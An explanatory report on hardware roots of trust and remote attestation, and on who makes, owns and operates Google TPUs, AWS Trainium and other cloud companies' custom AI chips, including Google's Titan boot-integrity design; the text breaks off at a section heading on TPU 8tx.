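# Roots of trust in Google TPUs, AWS Trainium and other cloud companies' own AI chips

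## What is a root of trust?

A root of trust is the small piece of hardware and fixed code in a computer that is assumed to work correctly and from which all the machine's other security checks start. It has become a matter for AI policy because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta now design their own AI chips and run most of them in their own data centers. Google and Amazon also designed the security hardware in the servers that hold those chips. Google's is called Titan, and Amazon's is part of a system called Nitro. A customer or government can have such a server report what software it is running, but the report can be trusted only if the server's root of trust works correctly.

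In computer security, a trusted component is one that is critical to the security of the system, and Red Hat's *What is a Trusted Computing Base?* (2021) explains that the label does not indicate whether the component can withstand an attack. The glossary entry *roots of trust*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the phrase "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security dictionary, gives the definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, which says the component has to behave as expected at all times "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". Calling a chip a root of trust therefore indicates how much depends on it, but not whether it deserves that trust.

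### The parts of an AI server

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are all accelerators. An accelerator sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, called the host, which runs the operating system, loads the model and sends the accelerator data. Network cards connect the server to others, since a large model needs many accelerators at once. The server usually also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board that lets staff restart, monitor and update the server remotely, even when the host is off.

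Each of these parts has its own firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or a server. The firmware that starts the host is only one image among several, according to *Platform Firmware Resiliency*, a guide from the open-source firmware project TianoCore. NIST's report *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2022) lists the firmware of management controllers, plug-in devices and accelerator cards among the targets that attackers modify. They do this because firmware runs before the operating system and underneath it, so checks that begin with the operating system start too late to catch the change. NIST's example is LoJax, malicious firmware that researchers discovered in August 2018. It survived a complete reinstallation of the operating system, and ordinary virus scans could not detect it.

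### Hashes, signatures and signing keys

Roots of trust rely mainly on two pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Engineers in this field call the hash of a piece of software a "measurement".

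A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a file (in practice, the file's hash). Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A firmware maker signs each release with a private firmware signing key and builds the public key, or a hash of it, into the device. The device can then check whether the maker signed a given piece of firmware.

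Whoever controls the signing key decides what counts as genuine firmware, and a thief who copied it could sign malicious firmware that every device of that model would accept. In *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*, Regenscheid therefore counts the keys stored in a server, along with the code that uses them, as part of the server's "Root of Trust for Update".

### Secure boot, measured boot and sealing

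A computer starts in stages. A small piece of code runs first and loads a larger program, which loads a still larger one, until the operating system is running. In what engineers call a chain of trust, each stage checks the next before handing over control, so confidence in the first stage extends to the last.

Each boot stage can check the next in two ways. In secure boot, it verifies the next stage's digital signature and refuses to run that stage if the signature is invalid. In measured boot, it hashes the next stage, stores the hash where later software cannot change it, and runs the stage whatever the hash is. Secure boot therefore keeps unsigned code out, but only measured boot leaves a record that an outsider can inspect.

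A valid signature shows that the right key signed the code at some point, but not which release it is. An old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so designers often add version counters that make devices refuse old releases. A hash identifies the exact release. Many machines use both signatures and hashes, since the two don't interfere with each other.

No earlier stage can check the code that runs first. Manufacturers often put this code in read-only memory, which malware cannot rewrite. NIST notes that the manufacturer cannot repair it either, which is one reason to keep the root of trust as small as possible.

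Measured boot also needs a safe place to store the hashes and a key to sign them. The standard part for this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many laptops and servers and built to a design from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. A TPM stores hashes and keys apart from the rest of the system, but another component has to supply the hashes, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues stress in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. Engineers therefore divide the root of trust by function. The code that starts the measuring is the root of trust for measurement. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* explains that the TPM serves as the root of trust for storage, which keeps the hashes, and the root of trust for reporting, which signs them.

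A machine can use its own record without sharing it, by sealing a secret. Sealing means encrypting the secret so that the machine can recover it only after starting approved software. Google Cloud wrote in 2024 that it seals the credential each of its data-center machines uses to prove its identity to the others. A machine that starts the wrong kernel, the core of the operating system, cannot decrypt its credential and so cannot join its cluster. Google calls this implicit attestation, because a machine that can use the credential must have started the approved software.

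Attestation proper is explicit: the device sends out a signed statement about its identity and the software it started.

### A worked example

The example device starts in three stages: boot firmware, then a bootloader (a short program that finds and loads the operating system), then the kernel. The root of trust is a block of read-only code beneath these stages. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters, whereas a hash in the common SHA-256 format has 64.

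1. The read-only code hashes the boot firmware, stores the result, 7c1e, and starts the firmware.
2. The boot firmware hashes the bootloader, stores 40b9, and starts the bootloader.
3. The bootloader hashes the kernel, stores e25d, and starts the kernel.
4. The verifier, a computer somewhere else, picks a fresh random number, 5081, and sends it to the device. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce.
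5. The device signs the values 7c1e, 40b9, e25d and 5081 with a private key that never leaves its hardware. It returns the signed statement with a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device.

The verifier now checks that the certificate comes from the manufacturer, that the signature matches the statement, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the three hashes are on its list of approved software. In this example, all four checks pass.

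Suppose someone adds a few lines to the kernel. The device still starts, because measured boot doesn't block anything, but the bootloader stores 9f03 instead of e25d. The device signs the new values together with a new random number. The certificate, signature and random number all pass the verifier's checks, because the device is genuine and its report is accurate. Only the comparison with the list fails, and the mismatch at the kernel shows the verifier which stage was changed.

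If secure boot had also been on, the failure would have come earlier. The bootloader would have found that the altered kernel no longer matched its signature and would not have started it.

An attacker who wants the altered kernel to pass has several tricks to try.

| What the attacker does | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| Changes 9f03 back to e25d in the signed statement | Signature |
| Sends a good statement saved from the day before | Random number |
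| Signs a false statement with a homemade key | Certificate |
| Installs a bootloader that records e25d for any kernel | List of hashes, at the bootloader, which the boot firmware hashed before it ran |
| Gets the manufacturer to build the device with read-only code that records false hashes | None |

The last row explains the pessimistic wording of the ISO definition. Nothing hashed the read-only code, so the statement would look correct. Birkholz and colleagues define roots of trust roughly as the components that the verifier has to trust on somebody's word, because the device produces no evidence about them.

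Real devices differ from the example in one respect worth knowing. They rarely report a separate hash for every piece of software and instead fold many into a few registers, memory cells that the software cannot overwrite. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* gives the rule:

new value = hash(old value ∥ hash of the measured data)

The sign ∥ means joining the two numbers end to end. The final value depends on every item and on their order, and no later program can restore an earlier value. The device also sends a log of the individual events. If the verifier repeats the calculation from the log and gets the same final value, it can trust the log and look up each item. Every software update changes the final value, so a list of approved values goes out of date quickly.

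### The five roles in attestation

The example involved a device, a verifier, a manufacturer and a list. In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published an architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, known as RATS, that gives them common names. A rented server illustrates how the names are used.

Suppose a hospital rents a virtual machine in Google's cloud. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and this one shares a physical server with other customers' machines. The hospital wants to send patient records to it only if it is running the right software.

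The *attester* is the device whose state is being checked, and it produces the evidence. Here, the attester is the virtual machine together with the hardware beneath it that takes and signs the measurements.

The *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware. If the server has an AMD or Intel processor with the right security features, Google Cloud passes on a certificate that AMD or Intel issued for that particular processor.

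The *reference-value provider* supplies the approved measurements, which are the "list" in the worked example. Google publishes signed values for the firmware of its virtual machines. The hospital would have to supply the values for any software it wrote itself. Such lists do not yet have a settled common format. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* shows that the proposed format was still a draft in early 2026.

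The *verifier* checks the evidence against the endorsements and the reference values, and signs a result. The hospital can use a verification service from Google or Intel, or build its own.

The *relying party* acts on the result. Here it might be a hospital computer that holds the key to the encrypted records and releases it only to a machine that has passed. The role is easy to neglect. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) observes that attestation results have no effect on security if they go into a log that nobody checks.

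RATS lets one organization hold several roles at once, and it doesn't prescribe the route that messages take. The virtual machine can collect a result from the verifier and present it to the hospital, as a traveler presents a passport. Or the hospital can receive the raw evidence and send it to a verifier itself, as an employer runs a background check. The hospital picks the verifier in the background check arrangement, while the passport arrangement requires the two sides to agree on one beforehand.

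Attestation is more complicated for a server full of accelerators because it contains many attesters. RATS calls such a machine a composite device, in which one component gathers the others' evidence and passes it on. A design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs, describes how a server or its management controller could examine the server's parts. The examiner finds out which devices are present, collects measurements from each, follows each device's certificate back to a trusted root, checks the signature over the measurements, and then accepts the device or decides on a remedy. The result covers only the parts examined, so even a flawless report on the host's kernel contains nothing about the firmware of an accelerator in the same server.

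### Trusted execution environments

Besides altered software, the hospital worries that Google's administrators, who control the physical server, could in principle read its memory. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's administrator is meant to be unable to read or alter. The processor typically encrypts the area's memory and keeps out other software, including the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. An environment can hold a single application or a whole virtual machine.

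Attestation lets a remote party rely on such an environment. The evidence contains a measurement of the code inside and can also include a public key generated there. The relying party can then encrypt its secret with that key. NIST explains that the relying party doesn't need to trust any other software on the server, because only the code inside the environment can decrypt the secret.

Google Cloud calls a machine "hardware attested" if its measurements are held in dedicated hardware outside the cloud provider's control, and "software attested" if they come from virtual firmware and a simulated TPM that Google controls. It classes Intel's TDX as hardware attested and AMD's older SEV as software attested. AMD's SEV-SNP is a mixture of the two.

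AI workloads are harder to protect because the host processor sends data to an accelerator, and the protection has to extend along that path. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators support encrypted connections that end inside the protected virtual machine, which keeps the host's operating system out of the exchange. A malicious host can still infer things about the protected work through side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing.

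### What a correct attestation leaves open

If every check passes, the verifier knows that a genuine device started software whose hashes are on the list, but not that the software is harmless. A kernel with an undiscovered flaw or a deliberate back door also passes if someone put its hash on the list. The Trusted Computing Group says that a hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit of the code. Auditing everything is impossible, so the group suggests that vendors undergo one audit on which all customers can rely, or that they publish the software they deploy along with a transparency log, a record to which entries can be added but not secretly changed or removed. A log doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code, but it makes it hard for an operator to deploy a malicious build and hide the fact later.

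The verifier also has little evidence of what the machine does after its software is hashed. The random number proves that the device signed the statement recently, but the hashes inside may date from a start-up weeks earlier, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. An attacker can take over a running program without changing the file that the device hashed. In return-oriented programming, for example, the attacker strings together fragments of code already in memory, so every instruction the machine executes comes from approved software.

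Even without an attack, boot attestation doesn't show what a server is used for, because an approved operating system will run any program its operator starts. A thousand servers could all pass boot attestation whether they spent the week forecasting the weather or training a large language model. Engineers can extend the chain upward so that the kernel hashes each application, but the same training program produces very different models from different data and settings, so someone would also have to measure those and maintain a list of acceptable ones.

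## Which cloud companies design their own AI chips, and where do the chips run?

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design AI accelerators, but only Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips make up a noticeable share of the world's supply. For years, outsiders could only rent these chips. Google began delivering TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, and Amazon intends to start selling Trainium in late 2027. A TPU may now belong to a company other than Google and run in that company's data center.

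### The chips and their makers

None of the four companies manufactures its own chips. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom, an American chip company, then does the physical design, which sets where the circuits go on the silicon, and orders the chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a contract chip manufacturer). Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who owns it, describes Google as buying its TPUs from Broadcom. Google may be adding partners. *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) reports that Marvell, a competitor of Broadcom, will help design custom chips for Google's TPU systems, but the report comes from a small trade site, and the chips may not be TPUs themselves.

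Annapurna Labs, a chip group inside Amazon, designs Trainium. It was part of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, until December 2025, when Amazon moved it into a separate organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Amazon's chief executive (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). The chip designers and the cloud operators still answer to the same chief executive, so the move doesn't give outsiders an independent check.

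Amazon also depends on TSMC. DeSantis called TSMC's limited capacity one of the main obstacles for Amazon's chip business, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Analysts have named Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip as Amazon's design partners. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, builds custom hardware for Amazon's data centers, and Amazon (2026) announced in September that the two companies would expand a factory in Texas for this work.

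Microsoft's accelerator is called Maia and Meta's is called MTIA. TSMC makes both, and Broadcom has worked with Meta on MTIA.

These suppliers have their own records, which are useful for checking a cloud company's statements. Broadcom knows how the circuits are laid out and must know roughly how many TPUs it has delivered. A government that doubted Google's count could ask Broadcom or TSMC for theirs. But neither company's records would show what firmware a particular TPU was running two years after delivery.

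The table lists the main chips. Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.

| Chip | Designer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | Google | In service |
| Ironwood (seventh generation) | Google | In service |
| TPU 8t and TPU 8i (eighth generation) | Google | Launched in 2026, one for training and one for inference |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | In service |
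| Trainium3 | Amazon | In service |
| Trainium3SR | Amazon | Announced on December 1, 2026; limited preview |
| Trainium4 | Amazon | First servers due in the second half of 2027 |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | In service |
| MTIA (several generations) | Meta | In service |

The newest entry, Trainium3SR, works alongside an ordinary Trainium3. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, the Trainium3 reads the user's input, and the Trainium3SR then generates the answer piece by piece. A service running on this system therefore depends on both kinds of accelerator, and evidence about one of them would cover only one of the two steps.

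### How much of the world's AI compute they provide

The best public estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which measures computing power in "H100-equivalents". A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An Ironwood TPU's peak is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million Ironwoods count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

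By this measure, Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies a world total of about 20 million. TPUs accounted for almost 4 million, or about a fifth of that total. Epoch AI's confidence interval for TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million, or about 15 to 23 percent of the total.

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI works backward from money. It first estimates what Google paid for TPUs, using Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue and reports of Google's share of that revenue. For 2025 this comes to about $12 to $13 billion. It then estimates what a TPU costs to produce from the cost of its parts, and adds Broadcom's profit margin to get a price. The last step is a division:

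number of TPUs = Google's spending on TPUs ÷ average price of a TPU

If the assumed price is wrong, the estimated chip count is wrong too. For example, if Google paid a fifth less per chip than Epoch AI assumes, it has a quarter more chips than estimated.

Epoch AI is less confident in its figures for Trainium than in those for any other chip family in *AI Chip Sales*. Amazon once disclosed a volume for Trainium2, and the large data centers known to use Trainium set a minimum, but the central estimates rely on indirect evidence and a few analysts.

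Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which probably uses Epoch AI's data, gives a rough idea of Amazon's share. Shipments in the last quarter of 2025 totaled about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Google's chips accounted for 976,000 of these, or about 22 percent, and Amazon's for 221,000, or about 5 percent. Nvidia supplied nearly two thirds.

All these numbers are uncertain, and the top of most of Epoch AI's intervals is about twice the bottom. The unit measures theoretical performance, but real performance also depends on memory and software. The count includes chips that have been delivered but not yet switched on, and it does not subtract retired chips. It leaves out Maia and MTIA because Epoch AI judges that Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. The data end in December 2025 and may already be out of date, because the industry is growing so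 fast.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Most of these companies still rely on Nvidia. Google is the exception, with about three quarters of its compute coming from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* A government scheme that could verify only Nvidia GPUs would therefore miss most of Google's compute but much less of Microsoft's or Meta's.

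### TPUs outside Google's data centers

TPUs ran essentially only in Google's cloud until early 2026. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that Google had begun delivering TPU systems to customer data centers in the second quarter of that year.

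IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* lists three ways Google earns money from TPUs, as described by Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud. Google rents TPUs out in its own cloud, sells TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centers, and sells TPUs through a cloud computing joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of the direct buyers.

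It is not entirely clear who sells TPUs to Anthropic. In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that Broadcom planned to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic, but Kurian spoke of Google as the seller. Both companies could be sellers, under different contracts. This matters to a buyer who wants to know which company will vouch that the hardware is genuine.

Oracle, which runs its own large cloud, is also to offer TPUs. Alphabet announced this in late October, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Google* (2026), a Greek newspaper report that draws on the broadcaster CNBC. CNBC called it the first time customers would have access to TPUs outside Google's infrastructure. This seems to conflict with deliveries that began months earlier, unless CNBC meant the first time customers could rent TPUs from another established cloud company.

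It is less clear whether Meta has TPUs on its own premises. Tom's Hardware titled its article *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, but the article itself reports that TPUs now run AI models in production at Meta, which would also be true if Meta rented them from Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has signed a cloud deal with Google, so the headline alone is weak evidence that the chips are in Meta's buildings.

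So far, Google sells few TPUs compared with the number it keeps. Ashkenazi expected Google to record a relatively small part of the revenue from its existing sales agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. For comparison, OpenAI reported a total computing capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

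TD Cowen forecasts TPU sales of $62.5 billion in 2027, while Wells Fargo forecasts $99 billion, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Even under the lower forecast, other companies would have many TPUs within about a year.

### Amazon's hardware in customers' buildings

Amazon, by contrast, keeps running the machines it puts in customers' buildings. Its Outposts service, which started in 2019, places racks of AWS servers on a customer's site. Amazon owns the racks, installs them and manages them remotely. In December 2025 it announced AI Factories, which apply the idea to AI on a much larger scale. The customer, typically a government or a large company, provides the data center space and the power. Amazon installs Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and its own networking equipment there, and operates them for that customer alone.

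In its own data centers, Amazon can rely on guards, locks and vetted staff as well as the server's root of trust. When an AI Factory is in a customer's building, the people with physical access don't work for Amazon, so more of the protection has to come from the hardware. The customer can see and count the machines, but Amazon still decides what software manages them.

Amazon may go further and sell its chips outright. On the company's earnings call in October 2026, chief executive Andy Jassy said it intended to offer Trainium outside AWS in late 2027. Infobae points out that this is a statement of intent, because Amazon has not published prices or a way to order. Xie and colleagues expect the chip on sale to be Trainium3.

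Jassy also explained why Amazon might keep most of its chips. Every maker of advanced chips gets a limited allocation from the same supplier, so each chip Amazon sells leaves it with one fewer to rent out. A sale brings in revenue immediately, but Amazon earns more in total by renting out the same chip in its own cloud for five or six years. Amazon expects to review the balance between selling and renting about once a year. Google faces the same choice, which suggests that both companies will keep running a large share of their own chips even if sales grow quickly.

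### Who owns, holds and runs the chips

The table sets out the arrangements. "Undisclosed" means that the announcements and press reports of the deal leave the point open.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who holds the chip | Operator | Who signs the firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs rented in Google's cloud | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| TPU systems sold to Anthropic and others | Customer | Customer, in its data center | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
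| TPUs in the Blackstone venture | Probably the venture | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| TPUs offered by Oracle | Undisclosed | Probably Oracle | Probably Oracle | Undisclosed |
| TPUs used by Meta | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Trainium rented from AWS | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| AWS Outposts (general servers) | Amazon | Customer | Amazon | Amazon |
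| AWS AI Factories | Amazon supplies it; legal title unclear | Customer | Amazon | Probably Amazon |
| Trainium sales planned for late 2027 | Customer | Customer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Maia | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft |
| MTIA | Meta | Meta | Meta | Probably Meta |

The ownership column simplifies the actual arrangements. A cloud company may share ownership of a site with outside investors or a data center developer, and a company can pledge its chips as security for a loan. Epoch AI therefore attributes ownership informally rather than by strict legal criteria.

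The gaps in the last column matter most for attestation. Devices check firmware against a built-in key, so Anthropic could sign the firmware of the TPUs it buys only if Google had built in Anthropic's key or provided a way to add it. Otherwise, whoever signs TPU firmware today would keep signing it after the sale. The buyer would still have to trust Google's updates, despite owning the chip, housing it and perhaps running it. This is an inference from how signed firmware works, because the contracts are not public.

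### Which AI developers depend on them

Anthropic depends on these chips more than any other outside developer. At the end of 2025 it was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents of computing power (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.72 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It rented most of this from Amazon and Google and owned very little. Amazon built Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, for Anthropic. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to a million TPUs.

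The split of Anthropic's computing between TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs is not public. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, which owns the data centers built for Elon Musk's AI company xAI, so it has alternatives to Google and Amazon. But moving a model to another company's chips takes engineering work, and few suppliers have enough capacity for a customer of Anthropic's size. If a government asked Anthropic to prove what software its servers were running, Anthropic would need evidence from machines that Google and Amazon designed and, in most cases, operate. Google also competes with Anthropic through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

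OpenAI depends on custom chips too, but less. At the end of 2025 it got most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that mainly rents out Nvidia GPUs. By late 2026, Amazon's chip business had come to rely most on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, Infobae reports. Pinterest, Uber and Nasdaq also use Amazon's chips.

Many other companies use Trainium without having chosen it. Amazon's Bedrock service gives customers access to models from several developers, and Jassy said that much of Bedrock's activity already runs on Trainium. A business that sends documents to a model on Bedrock may therefore be relying on the security of a Trainium server.

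Amazon, in turn, depends on Anthropic and OpenAI to fill its Trainium servers, so these two customers can demand technical details and inspections as a condition of a contract. An ordinary Bedrock customer has no such leverage, and a regulator would need legal powers to get the same access.

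## How does Google check that a server and its TPUs start correctly?

Google builds a small security chip called Titan into its servers. Titan checks a server's first firmware before the processor can run it, and Google's internal network blocks any server that has started unapproved software. Google has publicly described this process step by step since 2017. It has published far less about the TPUs in those servers, mainly short statements that recent generations have their own security hardware.

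Most of the detailed documents date from 2024 and January 2025. Each opens with a notice that Google's systems may change, so the design in use in late 2026 could differ from the one described here.

### What happens at power-on

Titan is a microcontroller, a complete low-power computer on one chip, with extra circuits for cryptography and for generating random numbers. Google designed the first version in 2014, and *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) explains how it works.

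A processor normally reads its first instructions from a flash memory chip on the circuit board. Titan sits on the wires between the two, so every byte of the boot firmware passes through it. Unlike a standard TPM, Titan reads the firmware itself and can keep the processor from starting.

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025), last updated in January 2025, gives the sequence:

1. Titan holds the main processor in reset, a state in which it cannot run anything. Meanwhile Titan runs code from its own read-only memory.
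2. Titan tests all its memory for tampering.
3. The read-only code verifies the signature on Titan's own firmware and mixes that firmware's identity into the keys Titan will derive.
4. The read-only code loads the firmware.
5. Titan's firmware verifies the signature on the server's boot firmware. The processor cannot read the flash memory until this check succeeds.
6. Titan releases the processor, and the boot firmware starts.
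7. The boot firmware configures the machine and may start further programs. The processor can hash these and send the hashes to Titan.

Steps 3 and 5 are secure boot, and step 7 is measured boot. Google calls the outcome first-instruction integrity because it knows what the machine ran from the first instruction onward. Some processors load microcode, small corrections to their internal logic, before the boot firmware begins, and Google can tell which corrections those processors fetched.

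Google signs both Titan's firmware and the server's boot firmware. It keeps the key for Titan's firmware offline in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. Several people must approve each use of that key. The January 2025 document doesn't describe the controls on the boot firmware key. Titan checks the boot firmware's signature again whenever someone tries to install an update, so malware on a running server can't simply write itself into the flash memory.

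### How a machine gets its network credential

A server with valid boot firmware could still start the wrong kernel, so Google seals the server's network credential. The credential consists of a private key, the matching public key and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Google's machines check one another's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a server without a working credential can't communicate with the rest of the fleet.

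Google Cloud set out the full sealing procedure in a document on boot integrity from May 2024:

1. Google's automation system starts a software update on a machine. It tells the credential service which versions the machine is supposed to run.
2. The credential service asks Titan for a sealing key that Titan will use only if the machine has started those versions.
3. Titan returns a key together with its policy, the conditions for using it. The service compares the policy with the versions it got from the automation system. If they match, it issues a new credential.
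4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key.
5. The machine stores the encrypted credential on its disk. At later starts, Titan decrypts it only if the measurements satisfy the policy.

Suppose researchers find a security hole in kernel A, and Google replaces it with kernel B. Google issues every machine a new credential that only kernel B can decrypt, and it revokes the old ones because a machine on kernel A could still decrypt its old credential. A machine that has missed the update will start, but it receives no jobs or user data until Google's repair system has dealt with it.

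The comparison in step 3 detects a Titan key with the wrong conditions attached. Google's automation system specifies which software versions are approved, and the comparison doesn't test whether those versions are any good.

Titan and the main processor are separate chips, so an attacker with physical access to the board could attach a device to the wires between them and try to capture the decrypted credential. Google acknowledged this attack in the May 2024 document, when it was still developing a standard defense. By January 2025 it reported that newer machines counter the attack with roots of trust inside the processor chip. The open design Caliptra is one such root of trust.

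### Why the keys have version numbers

Titan's own firmware can have security holes too, and an attacker might put an old release back after Google has repaired it.

Titan ties its keys to firmware version numbers. When the chip starts, its first-stage code checks the firmware's signature, reads the version number and passes it to the hardware that derives keys. The firmware can then access the keys for its own version and all earlier ones, but not later ones.

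Suppose version 4 of a chip's firmware has a serious security hole, and Google releases version 5 to fix it. A chip running version 5 can derive keys 1 to 5, so it can still open everything Google sealed to key 4 before the update. Google then issues the machine a new credential sealed to key 5. If an attacker reinstalls version 4, the chip accepts its signature and runs it, but version 4 can derive only keys 1 to 4, so it can't open the new credential. It can still open the previous credential, so Google has to revoke that one to shut the attacker out.

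Google describes what the keys can do without giving the formula. A chain of hashes is one common way to get this behavior:

key 4 = hash(key 5), key 3 = hash(key 4), and so on down to key 1

Anyone who has key 5 can quickly compute the lower keys. Computing key 5 from key 4 would mean running the hash function backward, which nobody knows how to do for a good one. The hardware starts the chain from a secret unique to the chip and gives each firmware version only its own key.

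The version number in this scheme is a security version number, which Google raises when a release fixes a vulnerability. Two releases with the same number can therefore contain different code. The number shows only that the firmware includes the security fixes up to a certain point.

Each chip has different keys, so a credential copied from one server does not work on another. Google has also contributed to a TPM specification that lets other makers' chips limit keys by firmware version in a similar way.

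### How Google recognizes a genuine Titan chip

All these checks depend on the signatures coming from a real Titan chip. Google gives each chip its identity at the contractor that packages and tests it, in a locked, automated room with no people present. A device that Google calls a Scribe, which contains a Titan chip, starts each new chip and has it generate a random secret. The new chip burns the secret into its own fuses and derives a public key from it. The Scribe never receives the secret, but it signs a record containing the public key, which Google stores in a database.

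When a server joins the network, Google looks up its Titan chip's public key in this database. Google therefore endorses every Titan chip. To confirm that a chip is genuine, an outsider would need Google to share the chip's record or a certificate based on it.

### What Google has announced about TPU security

None of the steps above has to involve the TPU, which runs firmware of its own.

Google's general documents mention TPUs only briefly. The January 2025 document on Titan says that the chip might sit next to a machine-learning accelerator. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (September 2024) covers the wider set of security hardware that includes Titan. It lists TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra helps to check, but doesn't name a generation. Neither document specifies which TPUs in service had which protection.

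A November 2025 technical brief on Private AI Compute, Google's service for running AI models on personal data, gives more detail. According to the brief, Google extended its Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware with Trillium to meet the service's needs. These machines run only attested workloads, which administrators cannot access. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) adds that the CPU and TPU workloads rely on an AMD-based trusted execution environment. It is unclear how much of this protection is in the TPU itself, because "extended to TPU hardware" could mean a root of trust inside Trillium, a Titan chip beside it, or little more than a protected host processor.

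The word "Titanium" in a TPU announcement isn't by itself evidence of a security feature. When Google Cloud announced in December 2024 that Trillium was generally available, it described Titanium as a system for moving work off the main processors, which makes training faster.

The clearest technical disclosure concerns Ironwood, the next TPU generation. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) listed three kinds of security hardware in *Ironwood*, a presentation at the chip design conference Hot Chips on August 26, 2025. They called confidential computing a key requirement for both Google's own teams and its cloud customers when they train and serve large language models.

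Ironwood has a root of trust built into the chip, with hardware support for secure boot. If the root of trust were a separate chip, an attacker could get between it and the TPU by tampering with the circuit board, but Ironwood's design prevents this.

It also has hardware support for secure test and debug. To find faults in a chip, engineers need special connections, which Google's September 2024 document describes as giving the deepest data access conceivable in a server. An attacker who could switch them on could read a model out of a TPU even if its firmware was genuine.

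The third feature is Ironwood's support for two mechanisms that work over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its attached devices. Data Object Exchange provides a kind of mailbox for structured messages. Component Measurement and Authentication uses such messages to let the host request a device's certificates and signed measurements. An Ironwood TPU therefore appears able to act as an attester itself, like the example device in the first section.

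Based on the Ironwood slides, the TPU appears to have hardware support for authentication. The slides don't describe the firmware that would use it, the certificates, or whether Google has turned the features on across its fleet. Authentication also doesn't encrypt traffic. PCIe has a separate encryption feature, called IDE, which Google said in September 2024 it was adding to its machines. The Ironwood slides don't mention IDE.

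Google presented its eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t and TPU 8i, at the same conference in August 2026. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* covers the talk at length, including memory, networking, cooling and the handling of failed chips, but doesn't mention a root of trust or attestation. Google probably kept Ironwood's security hardware in these chips, and its absence from a talk about performance is only weak evidence otherwise. Still, there is less public information about them than about Ironwood.

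### TPU 8tx, the confidential version

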